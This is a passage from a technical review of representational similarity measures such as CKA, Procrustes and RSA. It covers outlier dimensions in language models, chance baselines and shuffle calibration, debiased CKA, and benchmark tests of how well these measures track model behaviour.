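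Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these dimensions affected the models' predictions by setting each dimension to zero in turn and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

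They then tried several corrections and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best and improved the match in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones. Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning because cosines in those layers matched human ratings poorly, but this apparent loss came from the measure. Subtracting the mean alone was enough in most layers but did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions have very high variance.

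### One coordinate in Gemma-3

The same problem affects comparisons of directions in current models. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models represent negation in the same way across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in a word like "not", and averaged the differences in activations across the pairs to get a negation direction. They computed the cosine between every two of these directions, with and without the largest coordinate.

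| Model | Largest coordinate relative to the median | Its share of squared length, by language | Average cosine | Average cosine without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 525 times | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,093 times | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,198 times | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54 times | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 166 times | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
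| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 times | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Without the largest coordinate, the cosines between languages' negation directions lie between 0.64 and 0.68 in all six models. Including it makes the two larger Gemma models appear to share negation across languages far more than the others do. If one coordinate holds a share *m* of the squared length of both directions, with the same sign, and the remaining coordinates have a cosine of *c*, the total cosine is *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*. With *m* = 0.89 and *c* = 0.643, this is 0.96, which matches the inflated values. A dominant coordinate can also lower the cosine, as in Gemma-3-1B, where it makes up more than half of one language's direction and almost none of another's.

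A steering test supports the correction. The researchers added the negation direction to a model's activations during translation, or subtracted it, and counted how often this inserted or removed a negation. When they repeated the test with the large coordinate set to zero and the direction rescaled to its original length, the success rate changed by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on average, and by at most 4 points. The rescaling slightly weakens this evidence because it makes the remaining coordinates about three times as strong in the larger models. The test therefore shows that the model can reverse a negation without the large coordinate, but doesn't measure what that coordinate contributes at normal strength.

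### High CKA from a few components

Principal components can dominate a score in the same way, even if no single coordinate stands out. Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a second layer copies only the first three. The second layer has less than a quarter of the first layer's variance, yet its CKA with the first is 0.91. Its Procrustes similarity is 0.49.

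Cloos and colleagues studied such cases by optimising the scores directly. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it scored as highly similar to recordings of brain activity. As the score rose, they checked which principal components of the recordings the artificial data had captured, and whether a decoder could extract from it what the animal was doing. When they optimised CKA, the artificial data captured the largest component first and the smaller ones only at scores close to 1.

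In one experiment, monkeys attended to either the colour or the motion of a field of dots. A decoder identified which task the monkey was doing less accurately from artificial data than from the real recordings, even when CKA between the two was near its maximum. Random data with the same variances as a recording gave nearly the same sequence of captured components. This suggests that the distribution of variance, rather than anything particular to the brain, determines what a given CKA score requires.

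It also means no single threshold marks a good score across measures and datasets. On a single dataset, the score at which the decoder worked nearly as well as on the real recordings ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes, that score was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another.

Angular Procrustes captured small components at much lower scores than CKA did, but part of this advantage comes from its scale. It converts Procrustes similarity to an angle and rescales the angle to run from 0 to 1, which spreads out values near 1. For example, an angular score of 0.9 corresponds to a Procrustes similarity of 0.988. Cloos and colleagues found that expressing CKA as an angle also makes it more sensitive to small components. But the conversion doesn't change the relative weight of the components, which is still quadratic in CKA and linear in Procrustes.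 Ding and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about CKA in 2021 by deleting components from trained models, a test covered in a later section.

### Simple features take up more variance

A score weighted by variance would be reasonable if variance reflected importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether it does, using networks that had to compute several features at once. One small network received 32 zeros and ones and had to output an easy feature, the value of one particular entry, and a hard one, whether four other entries added up to an odd number. It learned to output both without error on new inputs.

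Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in the layer just before the output, the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. If each feature occupies one direction, the easy one gets about 100 times the weight of the hard one in CKA and about 10 times in Procrustes. The network still used the hard feature. Pushing the activations along that feature's direction reversed the network's answer about it without affecting the other answer, and this took a smaller push than the easy feature required. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature and fell to chance on the hard one.

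RSA gave misleading results for these networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks. Cosine distances gave similar results to Euclidean ones.

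The bias has at least two causes. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which leave different intermediate patterns in the activations. The gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted all of these patterns. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less variance than equally difficult common ones.

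The direction of the bias varies. Residual networks, a common type of image classifier, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. In another set of image tasks, the biases had mostly faded by the layer before the output. The networks were also small and trained on artificial tasks, so the figure of 50% against 5% shouldn't be carried over to large language models.

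Even so, the result weakens convergence claims that infer similar computation from a high score. Two models may have a high score because they share simple, common features, even if they compute difficult ones differently or not at all. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could explain why AI models with quite different architectures match brain recordings about equally well. Conversely, two models that compute the same difficult feature in different ways can get a low score.

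### What the largest dimensions do

Removing a dominant dimension from a comparison is harmless only if the dimension is irrelevant to the question being studied. Timkey and van Schijndel's tests on GPT-2 and XLNet suggested that dominant dimensions are often irrelevant, but later work on larger models found otherwise.

Macocco and colleagues set all the outlier dimensions in the last layer to zero at once and measured how often each model predicted the next word correctly. Accuracy fell clearly in six of the eight models, for example from 49.9 to 32.2% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 49.2 to 41.8% in Llama-3-8B. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed it by more than 0.1%. Timkey and van Schijndel studied different models and removed one dimension at a time, which can miss the effect of a group of dimensions that don't matter individually.

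In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions raised the probability of frequent words such as "the" and "in" almost regardless of context, and the remaining dimensions had to outweigh them whenever a rarer word was correct. CKA centres the activations, which removes most of this nearly constant contribution. It may therefore leave out much of these dimensions' effect on the model's predictions and still give a large weight to how they vary around their mean.

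Outlier dimensions can also hold what a model learned in fine-tuning. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then classified examples in each task by applying a single threshold to the highest-variance dimension. In GPT-2, this method was on average 3% less accurate than using the whole model, compared with 16% in BERT and 19% in RoBERTa. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. Dropping them from a before-and-after comparison could hide a large part of the change, though not necessarily all of it, since other dimensions may contain the same information.

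### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy for dominant dimensions makes the score invariant to some additional change to the activations. Many also remove an invariance the measure had before. The table assumes one applies the remedy to each model separately and then computes linear CKA.

| Remedy | Change that the score newly ignores | Invariance it gives up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the largest coordinates | changes within the dropped coordinates | rotation | may discard working parts of the model |
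| Drop the top principal components | changes within those components, while they remain the largest | none | may discard the strongest shared structure |
| Clip extreme values | changes beyond the limit | rotation, and shift if the limit applies to raw values | merges inputs that differ only beyond the limit |
| Standardise each coordinate | rescaling of single coordinates | rotation | magnifies coordinates that hardly vary |
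| Whiten | any invertible linear transformation | none | magnifies noise and needs many inputs |
| Replace each input's values by their ranks | any change that keeps the order of an input's values | rotation, and shift unless one centres first | discards most information about size |

Researchers now commonly drop coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a model's activations on clean and altered text, and removes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of training a student model to imitate a teacher, computes CKA with and without the largest 1% of channels in each model. In its five models, the largest channel was 32 to 83 times the median. Two models of the same lineage shared 93% of their largest channels, so part of the similarity between related models may come from inherited outliers. Researchers have to judge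 how many coordinates or components to remove, and the result can depend on that choice. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top seven principal components, the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still matched human ratings poorly. In RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better.

Clipping suits massive activations better than dropping the whole coordinate, because it limits the extreme values on a few tokens and keeps the coordinate's ordinary values on the others. Some comparisons of vision and language models use clipping.

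Standardising the columns makes CKA sensitive to rotation. It turns the layer [10u, v] from the four-input example back into [u, v], so the CKA between the two rises from 0.71 to 1. But rotating [10u, v] by 45° first gives both columns the same variance, so standardising leaves the score at 0.71. This sensitivity is acceptable in a hidden ReLU layer, where standardised CKA ignores exactly the changes that the weights can undo. It is harder to justify in the residual stream, where the weights can also undo rotations.

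Standardising also does little to help with massive activations. If a coordinate is large on one token in 512, standardising gives that token a value of about 23 and all the others about −0.04. The coordinate no longer dominates the layer, but it still records almost nothing except which token was extreme.

Whitening before CKA gives essentially CCA, with the weaknesses described earlier.

Ranking reduces the influence of a dominant coordinate only if it is applied before distances are computed. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked the coordinates within each vector, which limits any one of 768 dimensions to about 0.4% of the total. This improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. RSA with rank correlation instead ranks the distances between inputs. A dominant coordinate has already determined most of those distances, so ranking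 them cannot remove its influence.

It is therefore better to test what a dimension does before choosing a remedy. In Gemma-3, the steering test justified ignoring the large coordinate when comparing negation directions, because the model reversed negations just as well without it. That test would not justify leaving the coordinate out when comparing whole layers, because it may matter for something other than negation.

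## Similarity scores that arise by chance

Two models that share dominant dimensions can get a high similarity score even if they share little else. Models that share nothing can also score high when a layer has many dimensions and the comparison uses few inputs. A measure's chance baseline is the score it gives when the inputs of one model are randomly re-paired with those of the other, so that one model's representation of "cat" might be compared with the other's representation of "truck". For several common measures, this baseline is well above zero and differs between models.

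### Why unrelated layers have a positive CKA

Two unrelated columns of numbers almost always have some correlation in a finite sample. Over n inputs, their squared correlation averages 1/(n − 1). CKA sums squared covariances over every pair of dimensions, so chance correlations accumulate instead of cancelling out.

The Gram matrices also show this. For a wide layer of random numbers, the Gram matrix has large values on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and comparatively small values elsewhere. Any two such layers therefore have nearly the same Gram matrix.

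Shi and colleagues give the exact average of linear CKA over all re-pairings, a result that statisticians already knew under another name:

chance CKA = √(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, measured on the n inputs. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* distinguishes this measured value from the true one, which would take unlimited inputs to measure. For p independent Gaussian dimensions of equal variance, the true value is p, but the measured value is about np/(n + p). The table applies the formula to pairs of unrelated layers with 1,000 inputs.

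| Each layer | Measured effective dimension | Chance CKA | Chance neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gaussian dimensions | 91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 Gaussian dimensions | 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 Gaussian dimensions | 889 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 dimensions, a few of them dominant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last row shows that width affects the baseline only through the effective dimension. In practice, wider layers often have a higher baseline. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić compared image models of different widths within two families on the same 1,024 images. The score needed to exceed chance rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

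Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show with real data how misleading this can be. They compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had viewed pictures from 720 categories. When they shuffled the scans, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, CKA fell only slightly. With magnetoencephalography, a second recording method, CKA didn't fall at all.

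Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA partly reflects some general structure of brain data. The formula provides a simpler explanation. Shuffling the scans changes neither effective dimension, so the chance baseline stays the same. The formula also explains why shuffled scans behaved differently from random numbers with the same mean and spread as each point in the scan. Neighbouring points in a real scan are correlated, which lowers the effective dimension.

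### Baselines of other measures

The neighbour overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, regardless of layer width. If one model's k neighbours of an input are drawn at random from the other n − 1 inputs, each has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among the other model's neighbours. Researchers choose k and n, so they can easily keep the baseline constant across models. Overlaps from datasets of different sizes aren't directly comparable at the same k, because the baseline depends on n.

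Gröger and colleagues found that RSA stayed near zero on random data at every width. SVCCA hardly changed with width because it first reduces each layer to a few components. Procrustes similarity rose with width, as CKA did. PWCCA approached its maximum once the layers had about as many dimensions as there were inputs, for the same reason that CCA must equal 1 in that case.

A high baseline also distorts comparisons between layers that are related. Gröger and colleagues construct two layers that share part of their signal and prove that CKA approaches 1 as both get wider, however little they share. If the true CKA is 0.25 and the layers have eight times as many dimensions as there are inputs, the measured value is about 0.917.

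### Choosing the best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so many compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 24-layer models have 576 such pairs, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. If the scores were independent draws from one normal distribution, the highest would on average be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for the 24-layer models and 3.7 for the 80-layer models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this upward bias but doesn't remove it.

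This inflation is small if all layers have the same baseline. Under random re-pairing of 1,024 inputs, the debiased version of CKA described below has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so picking the best of thousands of layer pairs adds only about 0.005. Ordinary CKA scores can be inflated much more, because the baseline differs between layers. A deeper model is more likely to include a layer with a high effective dimension, and the maximum score may then come from that layer.

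### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score exactly as it will be reported. If the reported score is the maximum over all layer pairs, compute that maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and recompute the reported score. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 201 values, this is the 191st from the bottom.
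4. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

A perfect score remains 1, and a score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the shuffled scores lie close to 0.889. Rescaling gives (0.917 − 0.889) / (1 − 0.889), or about 0.25, so here the calibration recovers the true value.

The procedure also gives a p-value, which is the share of the 201 scores (including the real one) that are at least as high as the real one. For linear CKA, the procedure needs little computation because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of an existing Gram matrix. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair.

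Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated random matrices with 128 to 2,048 dimensions and 128 to 4,096 inputs, using 200 shuffles each. Raw scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs for most measures, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. This also held for distributions with more extreme values than a Gaussian. Unrelated pairs passed the threshold at most 5% of the time, as intended. When the team added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger.

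For the layer problem, they built pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of random numbers and eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The raw maximum rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced inflated scores, which is why step 2 repeats the whole search for every shuffle.

### When shuffling is a poor comparison

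The guarantee of at most 5% false positives relies on exchangeability, which means that if the two models were unrelated, any pairing of their inputs would be as likely as the real one. The random matrices satisfy this by construction, but real inputs may not. For instance, if 1,000 tokens come from 20 documents, tokens from the same document resemble each other, and a full shuffle breaks up these groups. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups or shuffling whole groups.

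Even when the shuffle is valid, two models can score far above chance because they agree on broad categories, while disagreeing about the individual inputs within each category. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) matched every input with a similar but wrong partner, so none of the original pairs remained. CKA was still about 0.19 higher than the average for random re-pairings that kept 80% of the original pairs. Shuffling within categories would test whether two models also agree about individual inputs.

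Calibration doesn't correct for massive activations either. If the same token's activation dominates the representations in both models, almost every shuffle pairs the two large activations with other tokens and gives a CKA near 0. The threshold is therefore low, and the calibrated score stays close to 1.

### Debiased CKA

CKA also has a correction of its own, which needs no shuffling. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of each Gram matrix and adjusts the centring accordingly. If Kᵢⱼ is an entry off the diagonal, rᵢ the sum of row i without its diagonal entry, and t the sum of all these rows, the adjusted entry is

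Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ) / (n − 2) + t / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

The score is then the cosine between the two adjusted tables. For the layers [u, v] and [u, w] from the four-input example, the adjusted entry is −4/3 for two inputs at opposite corners of the square and 2/3 for two at adjacent corners. Most products of matching entries are negative, which is why the score given earlier was −0.5.

Shi and colleagues prove that the average debiased CKA over all re-pairings is exactly zero. In Armenta's comparison of image classifiers, shuffled pairs had a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054. That test used 25,000 images and layers of at most 2,048 dimensions, so even the baseline for ordinary CKA could not have exceeded about 0.08. Debiasing matters much more with few inputs. In the brain-scan data, Murphy and colleagues found that only debiased CKA clearly distinguished real pairings from shuffled ones. It also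 recovered the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers of image classifiers and later areas resemble later layers.

Debiased CKA and CKA calibrated by shuffling agreed closely in Gröger and colleagues' tests, which is reassuring because the two methods work differently. Debiased CKA is simpler for a single pair of layers. Shuffling also works for measures without a known correction and can account for the choice of layers.

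### Too few recorded neurons

Neuroscientists also face the opposite problem, because they can usually record only a small share of the neurons in a brain region. This makes similarity look too low, and debiased CKA doesn't fix it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derive an approximation for neurons of equal variance:

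measured CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (D₁ − 1)/q₁) × (1 + (D₂ − 1)/q₂))

Here q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and D₁ and D₂ are the true effective dimensions of the full populations. If two identical populations have an effective dimension of 300 and researchers record 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1.

The error comes from CKA's denominator, which measures how well each recording agrees with itself. The denominator is too large because the same neurons appear on both sides of the comparison. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out the terms in which a neuron is multiplied by itself, much as debiasing leaves out the comparison of an input with itself.

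Murphy and colleagues concluded that debiasing removes the dependence on the number of neurons, since unrelated random matrices of any width have a debiased CKA of 0. Chun and colleagues reply that this holds only when the true CKA is 0, because the formula divides the true CKA by a factor, and 0 divided by that factor is still 0. Shuffling has the same limitation. Xiong and colleagues note that permutation tests cannot account for biased sampling of neurons or inputs.

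Chun and colleagues tested their estimator on recordings from two monkeys. They split the electrodes in one brain region into two groups. The CKA between the groups should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while their corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

Recording from a small number of neurons can also reverse a ranking of models. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* explains that the principal components of a small sample are mixtures of the true ones, and that the weaker components are lost first. In one simulation, the first model matched the brain's three strongest components, and the second matched the next three. The second model was more similar to the brain overall, but the first ranked higher when only 30 neurons were recorded.

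The paper's remedy assumes that the variances of the components fall off according to a power law, and uses that assumption to estimate the original overlap. It worked well on simulated data that followed such a law. When applied to 20 of the 103 neurons recorded in a monkey's visual cortex, it raised the score of every model compared and changed some rankings, but the true scores are unknown. Incomplete recording seldom affects comparisons between two AI models, because researchers can record every neuron in both.

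### What counts as a high score

Calibration tests only whether two models' representations are related at all. With 1,024 inputs, a debiased CKA of about 0.003 is typically enough to pass, and two language models could reach that just by both encoding sentence length. More inputs make even weaker relationships detectable. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no ground-truth scale, so a calibrated score of 0.3 indicates above-chance similarity but has no other fixed meaning.

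Calibration can still change which models look most alike. In comparisons of vision and language models, CKA appears to increase with model size, but calibration removes most of this increase. However, Shi and colleagues show that calibrating the maximum score over layers can itself reverse such a trend.

Judging whether a score is high requires a reference other than chance. Chun and colleagues used the similarity between the two monkeys, which was about 0.6 in an early visual area and 0.3 in a late one. Image classifiers also matched the late area less well than the early one, but relative to the similarity between the monkeys, their scores were about equal in both areas. For AI models, the reference could be the similarity between two training runs that differ only in their random initialization.

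## Tests of the measures on cases with known answers

Because nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, researchers test measures on cases they build, in which they have independent grounds for calling two representations similar or different. The grounds may be behavioural, for example that one layer supports a task and another does not. They may also come from how the networks were made. For example, two networks whose training differed only in the random seed should resemble each other more than two networks trained on different labels.

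Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took two requirements for similarity measures from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, meaning that its value changes when a change to the representation affects behaviour, and specific, meaning that its value does not change when behaviour stays the same. Meeting only one requirement is trivial, since a measure that always returns 1 is perfectly specific and one that changes with every rounding error is perfectly sensitive.

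### Random seeds, layers and removed components

The specificity test used pairs of BERT language models, each with 12 layers of 768 dimensions, that differed only in their random seed. Layer 7 of one model should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own network. PWCCA failed because it gave a larger distance between the two models' seventh layers than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA rated the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layers 4 or 10. Procrustes distance was in between, and distinguished layers of one network only if they were four or five apart.

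For the sensitivity test, the team deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the reduced layer's distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. They also trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probe was right 80% of the time on the intact layer (chance is 50%).

| Measure | Components deleted before the measure registers it | Probe accuracy by then |
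|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore missed the loss of about 745 of the 768 components, because it gives so little weight to directions with low variance.

Both tests rest on intuitions about what should matter, so Ding and colleagues replaced them with a general procedure. They collect many representations and choose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. For each of the others, they record the difference in accuracy from the reference and the difference according to the measure. They then score the measure by the rank correlation between these two differences.

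| What varies | Accuracy used | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | probe, matching questions with answers | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| BERT: seed and layer | probe, film reviews | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | probe, film reviews | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
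| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Image classifier: seed and layer | probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | – | 0.49 |
| Image classifier: seed | corrupted images | 0.04 | – | 0.06 |

(PWCCA is missing for the image classifiers because there were fewer inputs than dimensions.)

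Procrustes distance is the most consistent of the three measures, though rarely the best. The high correlations in the first two rows are limited evidence of a measure's quality, because probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and a measure that detected only depth would also score high there.

The row on misleading word overlap covers 100 models fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures, computed only from activations on ordinary sentences, partly predicted these differences. Some of the variation between seeds that the first test treated as noise therefore reflects real differences in behaviour.

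No measure did well on antonyms, numbers or corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these cases, which would leave less to detect. They published them as a challenge for future measures.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues presented a much larger comparison, *ReSi*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two tests take the known answer from the models' predictions, and the other four take it from how the team trained the models or which layers they compared. The table shows the results for one case, BERT fine-tuned on film reviews. Jaccard similarity is the variant of neighbour overlap described earlier.

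| What a good measure should detect | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy between seeds | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Differences in individual predictions between seeds | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| How many training labels were random | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| How reliably an artificial clue gave away the label in training | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
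| How heavily the training inputs were altered | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| How far apart two layers of a model are | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first two rows and the last row show rank correlations. The other three show how well a measure separates groups of five models, where each group was trained differently. Perfect separation scores 1, and random separation scores about 0.44 with two groups or 0.17 with five.

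PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, but it tends to give higher similarity scores to models whose predictions differ more. On ResNet18, an image classifier, it separates models trained with different clues almost perfectly (0.99) but hardly orders the layers at all (0.11). CKA scores 1.00 on ResNet18 in both the random-label and clue tests, far above its scores on BERT.

No measure is best in every domain. Across all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity does best on images, and measures based on neighbours do well on graphs. Procrustes always ranks in the top half.

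Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. The benchmark includes Procrustes distance with and without first dividing each representation by its overall size. On BERT models trained with random labels, Procrustes distance scores 0.86 without the division and 0.49 with it. Training on random labels evidently changed the size of the activations, and dividing by size removes that difference.

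The language results come only from the last hidden layer of BERT, its relative ALBERT, and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned as classifiers. The advice to prefer CKA for language models is therefore weak guidance for the middle layers of a large chatbot. The team also acknowledges that it can't fully control what models learn, so two models that behave identically may still work differently inside, which could distort the scores.

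### Which measures track behaviour

Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different inputs, so accuracy is a crude summary of behaviour. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared individual decisions instead. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each of 19 image models, some of them untrained. On 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs, they measured how similarly each pair of models classified the images and which mistakes they shared. They then correlated these behavioural similarities with the scores from each representation similarity measure.

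| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.64 |
| RSA | 0.52 |
| Linear regression | 0.26 |
| CCA | 0.19 |

Linear regression did poorly partly because the activations of trained networks predicted those of untrained networks well, which made the two look alike. CCA probably did poorly partly because there were too few images. The image sets had 160 to 1,280 images, while the last hidden layers of some of these models have 4,096 dimensions, which makes CCA close to 1 for any pair.

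The untrained models probably raise the correlations at the top of the table. Every behavioural comparison separated them clearly from the trained models, so much of a measure's high correlation comes from making the same easy distinction. Bo and colleagues also note that their results are limited to behaviour read out by a linear classifier and to object recognition tasks.

### Disagreement about the same language models

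The correct similarity between large language models is rarely known, but researchers can still check whether the measures agree with each other. In 2023, Klabunde and colleagues applied four measures to 11 language models with about 7 billion parameters each. All four measures are invariant to rotation and isotropic scaling, but the rank correlation between their similarity patterns averaged only 0.35 on a set of commonsense questions and 0.65 on programming problems. On the commonsense questions, Falcon stood out as unusual under Procrustes and Jaccard similarity, while GPT-J and OPT stood out under the other two measures. The choice of inputs mattered just as much, since patterns on the two datasets had an average correlation of 0.34.

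These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar dependence. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) studied 16 models, including recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral releases. It used a version of RSA that ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs once, then gives more weight to pairs that are close together in either model, so one measure can cover both fine and coarse structure.

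One test compared the local score with the ordinary RSA score on artificial data with a known answer, 20 points in five groups. Rearranging the groups but keeping the layout inside each gave a local score of 1.00 and an ordinary RSA score of 0.14. Keeping the groups in place but shuffling the members within each gave a local score of −0.16 and an ordinary RSA score of 0.93.

On web text, the language models resembled the second case. Ordinary RSA averaged about 0.53, but the local score was only about 0.10 when each input's neighbourhood covered 0.5% of the texts. Some of this drop is expected, because close pairs have similar distances and a little noise can reorder them. RSA again depended on the inputs. It was 0.48 across a varied set of sentences but 0.33 among sentences that shared a grammatical structure and differed in content.

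### Similarity relative to a decoder

Such disagreements need not be errors. Almudévar and Ortega derive their reconstruction score from usable information, which is the reduction in prediction error that the best decoder of a permitted kind achieves by reading a representation. The score is

1 − (squared error of the best reconstruction) / (variance of the target)

The score is the lower of the two values obtained by decoding each layer from the other. For the layers [u, v] and [10u, v], the score is 1 if the decoder can be any linear map, but 0.60, the square of their Procrustes similarity, if it can only rotate and apply one overall scale. The two layers are therefore equivalent only for someone who can stretch individual directions, for example by freely refitting a linear probe.

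To connect this with existing measures, Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. In the fully connected networks among them, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (0.91) closely followed the score for rotation plus scaling. SVCCA followed it less closely (0.65), possibly because it discards small components. CKA and Procrustes therefore agreed for most of these layers, although they can diverge widely when many faint directions differ. The experiments did not include transformers, so they don't show how closely CKA and Procrustes agree in language models.

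GULP, an older measure, lets users adjust the decoder. Harvey and colleagues show that it equals the average difference between the two networks' ridge regressions, which are linear readouts with a penalty on large weights. With almost no penalty, it compares the same information as CCA. As the penalty grows, it approaches a comparison of Gram matrices like the one in CKA. Users who know what penalty their probes will have can set GULP's penalty to match. GULP did badly on most of the BERT tests in *ReSi*, but those tests did not measure how well a ridge probe would transfer.

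### Problems with the yardstick

All these tests assume that behaviour is a fair standard for judging representations. This holds in only one direction, because representations that differ can still produce similar behaviour. When Almudévar and Ortega stitched pairs of layers together, the combined network almost always kept at least 95% of its accuracy if the reconstruction score was near 1, but it often did so even when the score was low.

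*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that networks with the same outputs can have very different hidden representations. It derives every combination of weights that solves a task perfectly in two-layer linear networks. Most of these solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In one, the hidden activations for a set of items form the outline of an elephant, yet the network still places every item correctly in a hierarchy. As with weight decay in Shi and colleagues' autoencoders, the Gram matrix becomes unique if the solution also keeps the weights, or the activations and output weights, as small as possible. A measure that ignored every difference with no effect on outputs would treat the elephant-shaped representation and a hierarchical one as the same.

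Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights constrains the representation, but good performance on new inputs and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Testing how networks respond to small random changes in their weights may therefore be a better yardstick than accuracy, at least where the linear theory applies.

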